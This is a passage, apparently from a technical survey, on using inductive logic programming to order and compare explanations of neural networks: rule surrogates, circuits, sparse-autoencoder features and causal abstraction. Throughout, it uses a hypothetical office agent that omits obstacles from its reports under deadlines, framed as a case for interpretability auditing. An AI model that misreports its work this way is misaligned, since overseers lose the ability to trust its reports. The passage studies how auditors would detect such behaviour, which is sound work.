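Neither rule θ-subsumes the other, so their wording doesn't show which is more general. Each rule has one nose and one mouth, so any substitution must leave A and B unchanged. The AlexNet rule then has no condition matching the VGG16 rule's `top_of(A,B)`, and the VGG16 rule has none matching the AlexNet rule's `left_of(C,A)`.

Comparing the rules by the cases they cover gives a different result. If the collages only move parts among the four original positions, there are 12 possible arrangements, because the nose can go in any of four places, the mouth in any of the other three, and the eyes fill the rest. The VGG16 rule covers only the correct arrangement. The AlexNet rule also covers that arrangement, and it may cover the one in which the nose and mouth are swapped. This depends on the face's proportions, because an eye high above the nose doesn't count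 as being to its left. If the AlexNet rule excludes the swapped arrangement, the two rules cover exactly the same collages.

The two rules still differ on other pictures. If both eyes are above and to the right of the nose, and the nose is above the mouth, only the VGG16 rule predicts a face. If the mouth is slightly above the nose, and an eye is above both and to the left of the nose, only the AlexNet rule does. Someone could make these two pictures and test either network on them to find out which rule describes it better.

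The fidelity scores can't be used to rank the rules by generality either. Each rule's score measures its agreement with a different network, using that network's own detectors. Even for a single network, a higher score would mean only that a rule makes fewer errors, and a rule can make errors by being too broad or too narrow.

The fidelity scores are also high in large part because the networks are accurate. A rule that picked out exactly the correct faces would agree with any of these networks on more than 99% of the images, and someone could write that rule without ever looking at a network. High fidelity here shows that the rule and the network both recognise correct faces, but not whether they do so in the same way.

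Rabold and colleagues say the VGG16 rule makes intuitive sense because it describes "a subset of correct constellations" of facial features. The rule mentions only one eye, so it is broader than a full description of a face and would also cover a picture with the second eye on the chin. Every collage with the nose and mouth in place probably also has both eyes in place. If so, no test image can show whether the network would accept a picture with a misplaced eye, and the learned rule and a narrower rule requiring both eyes above the nose fit the evidence equally well.

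Combining the two learned rules doesn't help. Their least general generalisation requires something above the nose and something above the mouth. This covers the collage with the nose and mouth swapped, which the networks should reject.

### Does the network work the way the rule does?

A rule can predict a network's output without describing how the network computes it. The VGG16 rule compares the positions of facial features, but the network could classify all 12 arrangements correctly by checking only that the middle position contained a nose and the bottom position a mouth. Shifting the whole face within the frame could distinguish these two methods, because the relations between its parts would stay the same.

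The detectors show that a layer's activations contain information about where the nose is, but not that the network uses that information. If it doesn't, the detected concept would fail Barez and colleagues' causal test for a feature. Rabold and colleagues acknowledge that the concepts they chose may not match the features that determine the network's decisions.

#### Learning from what the network relied on

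ILP can learn from estimates of which parts of the input influenced a network's decisions, instead of from the decisions themselves. *Generating Explanations for Conceptual Validation of Graph Neural Networks* (Finzel, Saranti and colleagues, 2022) proposes this for networks that process graphs, such as molecules represented as atoms joined by bonds. Existing tools give each point and connection in a graph a relevance score. Aleph would then search for rules that cover the more relevant pieces and exclude the less relevant ones.

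They tried the idea on figures made of coloured shapes, some of which were symmetrical. But they invented the relevance scores, based on what a person would expect a good network to use, so the experiment did not explain a real network. It did show that the rules depend on the threshold between "more relevant" and "less relevant". With a low threshold and few counter-examples, one rule included the pointless condition that the figure contain a yellow object. At the most balanced threshold, a comparable rule had no condition about colour.

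#### Removing the concepts in the rule

The Bamberg group's later system, CoReX, used relevance scores from real networks and added a causal test. Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024), in *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*, traced each decision backwards to measure how much each filter in the last convolutional layer contributed. They treated each filter as a concept, located it in the image, and gave Aleph the most relevant concepts and the spatial relations between them. One resulting rule identified a teapot by a spout to the right of a handle, which fits only teapots that face right.

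The researchers then switched off filters and measured how well the network still classified images. In one condition they switched off only the irrelevant filters, and in the other they also switched off the filters that appeared in Aleph's rules. If the network depends on those concepts, the second condition should reduce its F1 score.

| Task | Fidelity of the rules | F1 with irrelevant filters off | F1 with the rules' filters off too |
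|---|---|---|---|
| Picasso faces, training images | 98.60% | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| Picasso faces, test images | 99.80% | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Women or men, test images | 99.75% | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Teapots or vases, training images | 99.70% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tumour or healthy tissue, test images | 99.80% | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Fidelity did not reliably indicate whether the network depended on the concepts in a rule. It was at least 98.6% in all ten experiments, but when the concepts were removed, F1 fell in seven experiments and stayed the same in three. In three of the seven, it fell by less than 0.004. In the teapot task, the rules matched the network's decisions almost perfectly, yet removing every concept they mentioned had no effect. The largest drop in F1 came in the task where the rules had the lowest fidelity.

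The teapot result doesn't prove that the network normally ignores spouts and handles, because other filters may carry the same information and take over when the first ones are off. The large drops on the Picasso faces may come partly from removing so much of the layer. The second condition switched off more filters (44 more for the training images), and the researchers did not compare it with switching off 44 other relevant filters.

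Switching off filters also tests only the concepts, not the relations between them. A network that fails without its filter for mouths needs that filter, but it may not be checking that the nose is above the mouth. Testing the relation would require moving the parts while leaving them intact, as LIME-Aleph does when it swaps patches.

Another CoReX experiment shows that different sets of rules can match the same network's decisions almost equally well. One rule for recognising women relied on a visual flaw at the border of a photograph. When the researchers barred Aleph from using this flaw, it produced new rules that covered every earlier example except that photograph.

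### Near misses as test cases

A near miss is a case that just fails to belong to a concept. The computer scientist Patrick Winston used near misses in 1970 to teach a program what an arch is, for example by showing it two touching pillars with a block on top. *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming* (Rabold, Siebers and Schmid, 2021) uses near misses to explain rules that an ILP system has already learned.

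Their method changes a rule as little as possible and looks for a near miss, a case that fits the changed rule but not the original. Suppose the rule is that a grandfather is a male parent of a parent, and Ian is Kate's grandfather. Replacing "male" with "female" gives Jodie, Kate's grandmother. Replacing "parent" with "child" throughout gives a grandson. The method ranks near misses by how many of the people or objects in the explanation have changed, so Jodie is the closest.

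The grandfather rule defines who counts as a grandfather, so its near misses are never grandfathers. A surrogate rule is a hypothesis about how a network classifies, so each near miss can be used to test it. One near miss for the VGG16 rule is a picture with the mouth above the nose and an eye above both. The rule predicts that the network will reject this picture. If the network accepts it, the network doesn't need the nose to be above the mouth, and the rule is too narrow.

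Klayman and Ha's result implies that near misses can't show that a rule is too broad, because they all lie outside it. Only a picture the rule covers can show this, such as the face with an eye on its chin.

Researchers can also select near misses from existing records. Finzel, Kuhn and colleagues (2023) did this in *Explaining with Attribute-based and Relational Near Misses*, using videos of people showing pain or disgust, two expressions that look very similar. For each pain video, they found the most similar disgust video and listed the differences, including timing, such as whether the brows lower before the eyes close. Comparisons with the most similar videos produced shorter explanations than those with dissimilar ones. Like the grandfather example, this method explains rules learned by ILP, not a neural network.

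After three runs, the office agent's auditor couldn't rely on existing records this way, because her only honest report differs from the most similar omission in both the deadline and the people involved.

### Can people use the explanations?

Even an accurate rule is of little use to an auditor who can't apply it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recounts a standard that Donald Michie set in 1988 and that addresses this problem. A *weak* learner improves its predictions with data, a *strong* one also states what it has learned in symbols, and an *ultra-strong* one teaches people something they can use. Testing whether a learner is ultra-strong means measuring what people can do after reading its explanation.

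Much of the Bamberg group's evidence concerns what people prefer. In the near-miss study, 73 people rated different kinds of explanation from 1 to 5. Near misses scored higher than the general rule for understanding what does not count as a grandfather (4.30 to 2.95), but lower for understanding the concept as a whole (2.93 to 4.97). This suggests giving an auditor both. In the CoReX study, four bird experts generally preferred explanations that combined highlighted images with rules to explanations that used only one. They agreed fairly well about sparrows but much less about blackbirds.

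Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) measured performance in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*. Their system, first named LENS, uses language models to turn learned logic programs into plain English. An ILP system learns the programs, and two language models trained on computer code describe what each program does. Another model combines these descriptions into an explanation. Three models scored the results and rated these explanations above the handwritten templates that had worked in earlier studies.

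The programs described a strategy for finding a faulty part in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best test splits the remaining possibilities evenly, as with the auditor's choice of her next run. The researchers recruited 150 people and analysed results from 144. Of these, 40 learned from practice alone, 62 also read the language models' explanations, and 42 read short explanations written by experts. Participants then chose the first test in 15 new problems about circuits, blocked water pipes and searching an ordered list, and were scored on how much information that test would provide.

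The three groups did not differ significantly on any kind of problem. Among the 56 people who had done well on their first problem, those with expert explanations scored about one standard deviation higher on circuits than either of the other groups. The explanations from the language models gave these people no advantage over practice alone. The researchers found the advantage from expert explanations by dividing the participants in several ways after the main comparison had shown no effect, so a new trial is needed to confirm it. They suggest that the experts' explanations helped because they were brief and focused on the main decision rule.

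The study explained a diagnostic strategy, not a neural network, and newer language models may write better explanations. It still gives an auditor a reason not to rely on a language model's assessment of how clear an explanation is.

The explanations could also be wrong. For one of the three tasks, several explanations that the judges had scored highly made the critical error of ignoring the circuit's structure, and the researchers had to choose a correct one by hand. An auditor who uses a language model to put a rule into words should therefore include the original rule in her report, so that a colleague can check the wording against it.

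## Can features and circuits inside a language model be ordered this way?

The rules learned from image classifiers described which pictures a network accepts. *From Circuit Evidence to Mechanistic Theory* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2026) instead applies ILP to circuits, so each example is a piece of a network's computation. It appears to be the most direct attempt so far to compare mechanisms by θ-subsumption.

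They start from a practical problem. Researchers usually publish a circuit as an isolated result, and there is no standard way to state what it computes or to decide whether two teams have found the same mechanism. Aljaafari and colleagues therefore give each circuit two descriptions:

- The *causal functional signature* records what the components do. It combines estimates of each component's causal contribution with a profile of the roles of the tokens (words or pieces of words) involved.
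- The *architectural signature* is a logical rule about how the circuit is built. An ILP system learns it from predicates that don't depend on the size of the model.

"Layer 20" means nothing in a model with 12 layers, but "the last third of the layers" applies to any model. Here are two invented signatures of this kind:

```
copying(C) :- part(C,H), attention(H), late(H).
copying(C) :- part(C,H), attention(H), late(H),
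              part(C,G), attention(G), early(G), feeds(G,H).
```

The first rule fits every circuit with a late attention head. The second also requires an early attention head that feeds the late one. Because its conditions are a subset of the second's, the first rule θ-subsumes the second.

The functional signatures revealed different strategies for different types of task. In some tasks, attention heads copied information, while in others the network bound items together using its MLPs, the parts that process each token separately. The architectural signatures separated circuits by structure much better than graph kernels, which score how similar two graphs are, or a method that reduced each circuit to a list of numbers. The learned rules also transferred between models of different sizes and between architecture families.

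Transfer is valuable because the components often change. *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, by Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, examines how models represent semantic roles, such as who did something and to whom. In that study, 28 nodes accounted for 89–92% of the measured contribution, but only 24–51% of the components carried over between model sizes.

### An order over circuits is not an order over tasks

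An architectural signature is more general if it fits more circuits, but an auditor wants to know in how many situations a model misbehaves. Ranking explanations by the first measure can even give the opposite order from ranking them by the second.

Suppose some versions of the office agent have one component that responds to deadlines, and others have a second component that responds when the person who assigned the task will also read the report. Either component is enough to make the agent leave the obstacle out of the report.

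```
omission(C) :- part(C,H), reads(H,deadline), lowers(H,obstacle).
omission(C) :- part(C,H), reads(H,deadline), lowers(H,obstacle),
               part(C,G), reads(G,same_person), lowers(G,obstacle).
```

The first signature is more general because it fits any circuit with the deadline component. But an agent that also has the second component omits obstacles in more tasks than an agent with the deadline component alone, so the more specific signature belongs to the agent with the broader behaviour. If the agent needed both components to omit an obstacle, the second component would make the behaviour narrower. The auditor can't tell which case applies from a list of components, because that depends on how the network combines them.

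Ordering circuits by structure could still help a researcher look for a known mechanism in a new model. If someone has found a circuit for omissions in one agent, she can search for its signature in the next. She would then have to test which tasks activate the circuit, and she might miss the mechanism if the new agent implements it differently.

#### Circuits with a stated scope

A claim about a circuit can also specify the set of inputs over which it holds. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) introduces algorithms that find a circuit and prove that it agrees with the full model throughout a continuous region of inputs. Agreement over one region implies agreement over any region inside it, so these claims have the kind of order an auditor needs.

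The experiments used vision models, for which a region might contain every picture that differs from a given one only by a small change in brightness. Text has no obvious equivalent, since words can't be changed gradually. It isn't clear what region would contain all tasks with a deadline and no others.

Most circuits come without any such guarantee, and people infer their scope from their names. For example, researchers named certain attention heads "copy suppression" heads because they make a model less likely to repeat an earlier word. When the researchers disabled these heads, the model wrongly repeated words more often. *Case Study*, a web page about this finding, points out that the heads might have a broader function, such as correcting predictions, with copy suppression as one of its effects. Both explanations fit the tests on repeated words, so telling them apart would require examining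 predictions where the model is not about to repeat anything.

### Does a lower feature have a more specific meaning?

Mechanistic explanations often refer to features, as in "the agent omits the obstacle when its deadline feature is active". To order such explanations, an auditor first needs to know which inputs activate each feature.

Researchers often obtain features from a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations using only a few of its many units at a time. Each unit is a candidate feature. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2026) identifies each feature with the set of inputs that activate it, which is much like defining an explanation by its scope. One feature lies below another if every input that activates the first also activates the second.

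Features then behave like the conditions of a rule, because requiring another active feature can only shrink the set of inputs that qualify. Zhang and colleagues organise these sets with *formal concept analysis*, a mathematical method that pairs each set of inputs with all the features that are active on the whole set. The pairs form a lattice, as reduced clauses do.

Real features rarely nest perfectly, so the researchers allowed exceptions. They defined a feature's *upper feature* as the smallest other feature active on at least 70% of the tokens where the first feature is active. They applied this definition to 269,580 features from 36 SAEs, all trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google.

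The researchers tested whether "below" meant "more specific in meaning" by describing each feature in a pair with a rule and trying the rules on new tokens. A pair passed if the upper feature's rule matched the lower feature's tokens and the lower feature's rule did not match the rest of the upper feature's tokens.

| Upper feature | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|
| active on under 1% of tokens | 70% |
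| active on over 10% of tokens | 3% |
| replaced by another feature of the same size | 0% |

In one successful case, features for Reuters and CNN lay below a feature for news media. But 87% of the lower features had a wide upper feature, so most of the order carried no information about meaning. An auditor could get some use from the lattice by ignoring every relation whose upper feature is wide.

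#### From human concepts to features

Zhang and colleagues also started from concepts whose order was already known. Every token that starts with "st" also starts with "s", so "starts with st" is strictly more specific than "starts with s". For each concept, they found the smallest feature that was active on at least 70% of its tokens, and checked whether the features were nested in the same way as the concepts.

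Of 58,104 nested pairs of concepts, only 0.8% kept their order. In 39% of the pairs, both concepts led to the same feature or to indistinguishable ones, and in 29% the two features weren't nested. Failures to nest were far rarer with random sets of tokens, so chance doesn't explain them.

The features' meanings were close to the human concepts but not identical. The feature for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", so it seemed to mean roughly "b near the start". A token that starts with "tw" has both letters near the start. The smallest feature that covered such tokens belonged to "w", so the concept "starts with tw" ended up below "w" instead of "t".

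"Urgent deadline" is more specific than "deadline", but the features an auditor finds for the two phrases may not be ordered the same way. The features may overlap only partly, or she may find a single feature for both. To order features, she has to compare the inputs that activate them rather than their labels.

#### What two features share

Combining features can also produce conditions that no single feature represents. Zhang and colleagues examined 120 pairs of features that were active together much more often than chance would predict. In 31% of these pairs, a simple rule gave a good description of the tokens that activated both features. In one pair, one feature responded to forms of "add" and the other to verbs for sorting and arranging, and the tokens that activated both were verbs such as "insert", "attach" and "delete".

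Six pairs had no describable pattern in common, so being active together is not enough to make a combination meaningful. A language model rated the overlap as capturing what the two features shared in 38% of the pairs with a good rule and 37% of the others, so its ratings didn't help separate the two groups.

#### Why exceptions weaken the order

A 70% threshold makes the order easier to apply but removes transitivity, the property that makes it useful for pruning. Suppose ten tokens activate feature A, and seven of them also activate B. A hundred tokens activate B, and seventy of them also activate C. A then lies below B, and B lies below C. But the seven tokens that activate both A and B may all be among the thirty that activate B and not C, and A's other three tokens may not activate C either, so there may be no token that activates both A and C.

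This can't happen with exact subsets, which is why an ILP system can discard a rule together with everything above or below it. If there are exceptions, the auditor would have to compare each pair of features directly. The same problem arises if she treats one explanation as more general than another because it covers "nearly all" of the other's cases.

### When a specific feature replaces a general one

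In *feature absorption*, a general feature fails to activate on an input it should cover because a more specific feature activates instead. David Chanin and colleagues studied this using features for the first letters of words. Barez and colleagues list it among the failure modes of SAEs, along with features that change between training runs with different random starts.

Absorption happens because an SAE's training favours using few features at once. If a feature for "starts with st" is active, it can also carry the information that the word starts with "s". The SAE can then leave the general "s" feature inactive, using one fewer feature while losing little information.

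Suppose the office agent's SAE has one feature for deadlines and another for the end of the financial quarter, when every task is due. The agent omits obstacles in all rushed tasks, but at the end of the quarter only the more specific feature is active. The auditor finds omissions when the deadline feature is inactive and may wrongly conclude that the agent has a second trigger. If the company monitors only the deadline feature, it will miss the end-of-quarter tasks.

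The deadline explanation is correct here, but the feature called "deadline" has a narrower scope than the word. She can correct for this in her background knowledge by stating that either feature indicates a deadline:

```
deadline(E) :- active(E,deadline_feature).
deadline(E) :- active(E,quarter_end_feature).
```

To write the second rule, she has to know which feature took over.

#### How common it is

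Zhang and colleagues measured absorption with a criterion from Chanin's group. They used a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, to detect each token's first letter. They counted a token as absorbed if the probe identified the letter correctly, none of the general features for that letter was active, and some other active feature supplied at least 40% of the signal for the letter.

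The absorption rate depended heavily on how the SAE was built. Some SAEs keep only a fixed number of the strongest features for each token. Among those with about 65,000 features, absorption affected 22–32% of correctly classified tokens when 20 to 40 features could be active per token. In every SAE of this kind that allowed at least 160 active features, the rate was 2.4% or lower. The general feature usually had a positive signal on the tokens it missed, but other features had stronger signals.

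Zhang and colleagues found that 99.99% of the absorbing features in the lattice were neither above nor below their general feature, so a search just below the general feature would miss almost all of them. About half of the absorbing features' tokens didn't start with the letter in question. In one SAE with about 4,000 features, the "s" feature and a feature for the fragment "st" overlapped, but neither contained the other. The "s" feature missed 682 tokens, 306 of which activated the "st" feature, and the "st" feature was also active on "estanding", which doesn't start with "s".

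Allowing more active features removes most absorption, but it causes another problem:

| Features active per token | Chance that the general feature is active when a specific one is |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0.41 |
| 160 | 0.91 |
| 640 | 0.99 |

At 640, the main feature for a letter was active on at least half the tokens for each of about nine letters on average, so it no longer identified its own letter. The language model was the same in all three rows, so whether one feature lies below another depends partly on a setting the researcher chose. An auditor who reports such an order should also report the setting.

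### Rules with exceptions

SAE features are easier to order if the conditions that activate them are written as rules. *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) extracts such rules from GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 language model. It studies attention heads, which control how much information the model takes from each earlier token when processing the current one.

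For each feature in a head's output, they looked for pairs of input features, one on an earlier token and one on the current token. With 24,576 input features, there are about 600 million possible pairs. They narrowed these down in three steps:

1. Find the 100 earlier-token features that promote the output feature most.
2. For each of these, find the 100 current-token features that pay it the most attention. This gives 10,000 pairs.
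3. Rank the pairs by their weights, or by their estimated effect on a small set of training texts, and keep the best.

Each pair gives a *skip-gram rule*, which applies when one token appears somewhere before another. For example, one feature was active on "then" when "If" came earlier. Most features needed more than one rule, and a majority could be described well with about 100 each. The rules generally described features less well in later layers.

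#### Absence rules

Some features also depended on what was missing. One was active on "com" when "://" came earlier, so it seemed to detect the end of a web address. But if "twitter" also appeared, that word drew attention away from "://" and suppressed the feature. In ILP notation, the simple rule and the rule with the exception look like this:

```
active(T) :- word(T,com), before(S,T), word(S,'://').
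active(T) :- word(T,com), before(S,T), word(S,'://'),
             not seen_before(T,twitter).
```

The second rule adds a condition, so it is more specific. Broadening the exception after "not" would make the rule narrower still. For example, if the exception covered the name of any social network instead of only "twitter", the rule would exclude more texts. An auditor who generalises a rule by replacing words with broader categories therefore has to treat exceptions differently.

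Friedman and colleagues found a possible suppressor for most features, and even in the first layer, more than a quarter of features had one. Among texts that matched a skip-gram rule, between 5% and 25% also contained the suppressor. To test whether suppressors had a causal effect, they added a suppressing word to the start of texts that activated first-layer features. The activation fell, and it fell further as they added more copies.

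People who look only at the texts that activate a feature most will rarely notice an absence rule. They see many web addresses and conclude that the feature detects web addresses. The broad explanation obscures an exception, as it did with the model that misbehaved only when the conversation turned to the sea.

Friedman and colleagues' own evaluation could also miss exceptions. It compared the most strongly activating texts with random inactive ones, a method they acknowledge favours recall over precision. A random text is unlikely to be a near miss, such as a Twitter address, so the two rules above would probably score similarly, although only the second describes the exception.

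Other features depended on counts. One tended to be more active when "games" appeared several times. A rule that requires three occurrences is more specific than one that requires two, so simple counts fit the order well. Comparisons between two counts are harder to place in the order, because adding a word can switch the feature on or off, depending on the word.

The researchers did not arrange their rules from specific to general, so we don't know whether doing so would reveal anything new about GPT-2. Shortcuts in the search for logical descriptions may also miss the best one. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2026) showed that, for neurons in image networks, a common search method missed the best-matching formula in 10–40% of cases with overlapping concepts.

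### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even with reliable features, several mechanisms can fit all the evidence. Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested this in networks small enough to check every candidate. They trained the networks on Boolean functions, which turn yes/no inputs into a yes/no output, and tried two strategies for finding mechanisms. One was to find a circuit that reproduced the network's output and then work out what it computed. The other was to start with possible algorithms and search the network for parts that matched.

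Neither strategy gave a unique answer. The first produced several circuits with zero error, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. The second yielded several algorithms that matched the network's internal behaviour perfectly, and the same algorithm could match different parts of the network.

A toy version of the office agent shows how this can happen. Suppose three internal units each switch on when there is a deadline, and the agent omits the obstacle if at least one is on. The auditor tests every circuit by switching off the units outside it. Seven of the eight possible circuits reproduce the behaviour exactly, and only the empty one fails. If she prefers the smallest circuit, she still has three candidates, each with one unit. None of these contains another, and all cover the same tasks.

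*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a more general reason to expect such ties. For a fixed set of test inputs, it treats a circuit's effect on the output as the sum of its connections' individual contributions, plus a small remainder. There are far more sets of connections than distinguishable totals, so some different sets must have almost the same effect.

Suppose 100 connections can each be kept or removed, which gives 2¹⁰⁰ circuits, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰. The auditor measures each circuit's effect on ten prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1, and treats results in the same thousandth as equal. There are 1000¹⁰ = 10³⁰ possible sets of results, fewer than the number of circuits, so at least two circuits must give the same results. With 200 connections, there would be more than 10³⁰ circuits for each possible set of results, on average. Matching results therefore can't prove that two circuits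 are the same, though counting alone doesn't show that the matching circuits reproduce the full model's behaviour.

More prompts would distinguish some of these circuits, but not the three units in the toy agent, which behave identically on every task.

### Ordering mechanisms by coarseness

*Causal abstraction* is a different way to order mechanistic explanations. It compares a network with a simpler causal model, made up of a few variables and rules for computing each one from earlier ones. A translation maps the network's activations to the values of these variables. The simpler model is an exact abstraction if changing a variable in it always has the same result as making the corresponding change in the network.

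At one extreme is a model that goes straight from the input to the output. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that every network has a trivial causal model of this kind, with the output as its only hidden variable. Adding variables gives a more detailed account. For the office agent, an auditor might have these three:

- the task determines whether the report omits the obstacle;
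- the task determines whether the agent is under time pressure, which determines whether the report omits the obstacle;
- separate signals for the deadline and the task's length determine the time pressure, which determines whether the report omits the obstacle.

If all three are exact abstractions of the same agent, each is coarser than the next, but all have the same scope.

Circuits fit into the same theory. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) shows that the claim "this circuit is sufficient for the behaviour" corresponds to a causal model whose only variables are the input, whether the connections outside the circuit have been cut, and the output. The claim is correct if cutting those connections leaves the behaviour unchanged. It is a very coarse explanation, even when the circuit diagram is detailed, because it doesn't describe what the components compute.

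#### Three algorithms that all match

The order by coarseness also has gaps. Suppose the agent omits obstacles only when the task is long, it has a deadline, and the person who assigned it is also the reader. The agent has one internal signal for each condition and omits obstacles when all three are on. Three algorithms describe this differently.

| Algorithm | Combined first | Added second |
|---|---|---|
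| A | deadline, long task | same person |
| B | deadline, same person | long task |
| C | long task, same person | deadline |

To test algorithm A, the auditor runs the agent on a short, unhurried task with one person in both roles. During the run, she replaces the deadline and length signals with those from a long, rushed task involving two people. The algorithm predicts that the agent will omit the obstacle, because the first step now gives "yes" and one person still has both roles. In the network, all three signals are on, so the agent does omit it.

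If she copies over the deadline and same-person signals instead, the first step of algorithm B gives "no", because two people were involved, so the algorithm predicts an honest report. The network's report is honest, because its same-person signal is now off. Every replacement of this kind, for any pair of tasks, gives the result algorithm B predicts, and the same is true of algorithm C.

All three algorithms therefore match perfectly, although the network never combines two conditions before the third. None is a coarser version of another, so the order by coarseness can't rank them. They also predict omissions in the same tasks, so they tie in the order by scope. In this network, the auditor could prefer a more detailed model with three separate signals, which also matches and spares her from choosing among the three algorithms. In a larger network, she may not know whether such a model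 exists, and several detailed models may compete in the same way.

### What to do with rivals that cannot be ranked

If two mechanisms agree on every possible input, the choice between them matters little for predicting behaviour but a great deal for changing the model. In the toy agent with three deadline units, an engineer might find a circuit with one unit, remove that unit and expect honest reports. The agent would still omit obstacles because the other two units remain. Something similar may have happened when the CoReX researchers removed every concept in the teapot rules and the classifier worked as well as before.

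An auditor can check for such backups by removing the circuit she found and testing the behaviour again. A circuit that reproduces the behaviour is sufficient for it, but is necessary only if the behaviour stops when the circuit is removed. Since each of the three units is sufficient and none is necessary, an accurate report would describe all three, not just the first she found.

Other competing explanations agree only on the tests run so far. Suppose one team finds a circuit that responds to deadlines, and another finds a circuit that responds when the person who assigns the task also reads the result. Both circuits reproduce the agent's behaviour in the first three runs. They are mechanistic versions of the deadline and same-person explanations, which the order couldn't rank, so it can't rank the circuits either. The auditor has to tell them apart with another run, such as a rushed task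 that one person assigns and another reads.

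## How large a problem can these methods handle?

The office agent's auditor has been comparing a few short rules, using runs that fit in a small table. A real audit might involve dozens of conditions and thousands of runs. The size of problem these methods can handle depends on how long it takes to compare two explanations, how many explanations are possible, how many she has to store, and how much work it takes to describe every run in the explanations' terms.

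### Comparing two rules

Checking that a given substitution turns one clause into a subset of another is easy, but finding the substitution can be hard. If the first clause has v variables and the second contains t different variables and names, there are tᵛ possible substitutions. The same-person rule and the combined rule have two variables each, so there are 2² = 4 substitutions to try, but two rules with ten variables each would have 10¹⁰, or ten billion.

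*SAT-Based Subsumption Resolution* (2024) notes that deciding whether one clause subsumes another is NP-complete. This means the problem is as hard as any whose solutions are easy to check, and no known method is fast in every case.

Short rules are usually quick to compare because most substitutions fail at once. For example, `deadline(E)` can only match another `deadline` literal. The hard cases have one predicate that occurs many times. Suppose a rule requires four people to have emailed each other in a ring, and the auditor wants to know whether it covers a task in which twenty people exchanged emails. Every literal is an `emailed` literal, so the program has to search the network of emails for a ring. Haussler (1989), in *Learning Conjunctive Concepts in Structural Domains*, points out that this is a well-known NP-complete problem if different variables must stand for different people.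 He notes that limiting the number of objects in each case avoids the difficulty. With at most four people per task, a rule with four variables for people has no more than 4⁴ = 256 substitutions to try.

Theorem provers, programs that search for mathematical proofs, face the same problem with longer clauses. *SAT-Based Subsumption Resolution* passes such comparisons to a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to make a yes/no formula true. In encodings of this kind, each yes/no variable stands for a possible match between a literal in one clause and a literal in the other, and the solver looks for a set of matches that agree on a single substitution. *SAT Solving for Variants of First-Order Subsumption* (2024) develops this approach further.

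Ordering 1,000 rules may require 999,000 tests, since each pair needs one in each direction. At a thousandth of a second per test, that takes about 17 minutes. For short rules, the number of rules matters more than the difficulty of comparing any two.

### Too many rules to try

*Honey, I Shrunk the Hypothesis Space (Through Logical Preprocessing)* (Cropper, Gouveia and Cerna, 2026) gives an example with eight relations about lists and numbers, such as "is the first element of" and "is odd". If a rule may have up to four literals and four variables, there are at least 3,183,545 possible rules. Any subset of these rules is a hypothesis, so there are at least 2³¹⁸³⁵⁴⁵ hypotheses, a number with nearly a million digits. Even if each hypothesis must have exactly two rules, there are about five trillion.

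When a hypothesis fails, Popper discards many others without testing them. Cropper and colleagues shrink the search further by removing rules before it starts.

#### Rules that are never worth testing

Their program, Shrinker, examines the background knowledge and looks for four kinds of pointless rule.

| Kind | Conditions in the rule | Why the rule is pointless |
|---|---|---|
| unsatisfiable | `odd(B), even(B)` | no number is both |
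| implication reducible | `int(B), odd(B)` | every odd number is an integer, so the first condition adds nothing |
| recall reducible | `head(A,B), head(A,C)` | a list has only one first element, so B and C are the same |
| singleton reducible | `len(A,B)`, with B nowhere else | every list has a length, so the condition is always true |

The office agent has rules of each kind. No task is both short and long. If every audit has a deadline, a rule that requires an audit doesn't also need to require a deadline. If each report has exactly one reader, a rule needs only one `reader` condition, and "somebody reads the report" is true of every report.

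Shrinker builds small combinations of conditions and uses a logic solver to check them against the background facts. It normally runs for ten seconds. It doesn't use the examples, so an auditor could reuse the results for another behaviour of the same agent.

The paper's abstract reports a drop in learning time from over 10 hours to 2 seconds. The detailed results give different figures for two tasks about the rules of games. Learning time fell from 10 hours to 33 seconds on one task and from 6.5 hours to 1 second on the other. In a separate experiment that stopped Popper after an hour, the time for the second task fell from 60 minutes to 2 seconds.

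Most tasks gained much less. Of 419 tasks, 178 became faster, by an average of 20 minutes or 81%. Another 18 became slower, by about a second on average, and the other 223 showed no significant difference. Many of the searches without shrinking hit the one-hour limit, so the true time savings may be larger. Removing implication-reducible rules helped most, speeding up 154 tasks on its own. Giving Shrinker 100 seconds instead of 10 made about as many tasks slower as faster.

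Shrinker guarantees only that a best-scoring hypothesis stays in the search, so it may remove other explanations that fit. It also assumes that the background facts are complete and correct. If none of the recorded audits has a client as a reader, Shrinker treats audits for clients as impossible and removes every rule that requires one, although the agent may get such a task later. An auditor should therefore exclude only combinations that are impossible by definition, such as a task that is both short and long.

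#### Copies of the same rule

The program also wastes time checking rules that differ only in the names of their variables. A rule with eight variables besides those in its head can appear in up to 8! = 40,320 versions. A symmetry-breaking method published by Cropper and colleagues in 2025 removes many of these by putting the variables in alphabetical order. If a condition mentions A and C but skips B, then B must appear in a condition that comes earlier in a fixed order. Otherwise, the program discards that version and keeps one with the variables renamed.

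The benefit grows with the number of variables. On one task, which involved telling eastbound trains from westbound ones, Popper spent this long generating hypotheses:

| Variables allowed | Without symmetry breaking | With symmetry breaking |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 125 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 8 | 1,411 seconds | 7 seconds |
| 9 | stopped after an hour | 17 seconds |

Across 449 tasks, the time spent generating hypotheses fell significantly on 97 and rose on one. Total learning time, which includes testing the hypotheses, fell on 128 tasks, by a median of 54 seconds, and rose on 12. Unlike with Shrinker, the auditor loses no explanations with this method.

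#### Learning without a full search

Some newer systems do not search the whole space. *ALBI* (2026) keeps Popper's cycle of generating, testing and learning from failures, but uses a language model rather than a solver to write the hypotheses. It follows several candidates at once because language models tend to repeat similar suggestions. Like the weighted method of Piriyakulkij and colleagues, it can miss an explanation that the language model never proposes.

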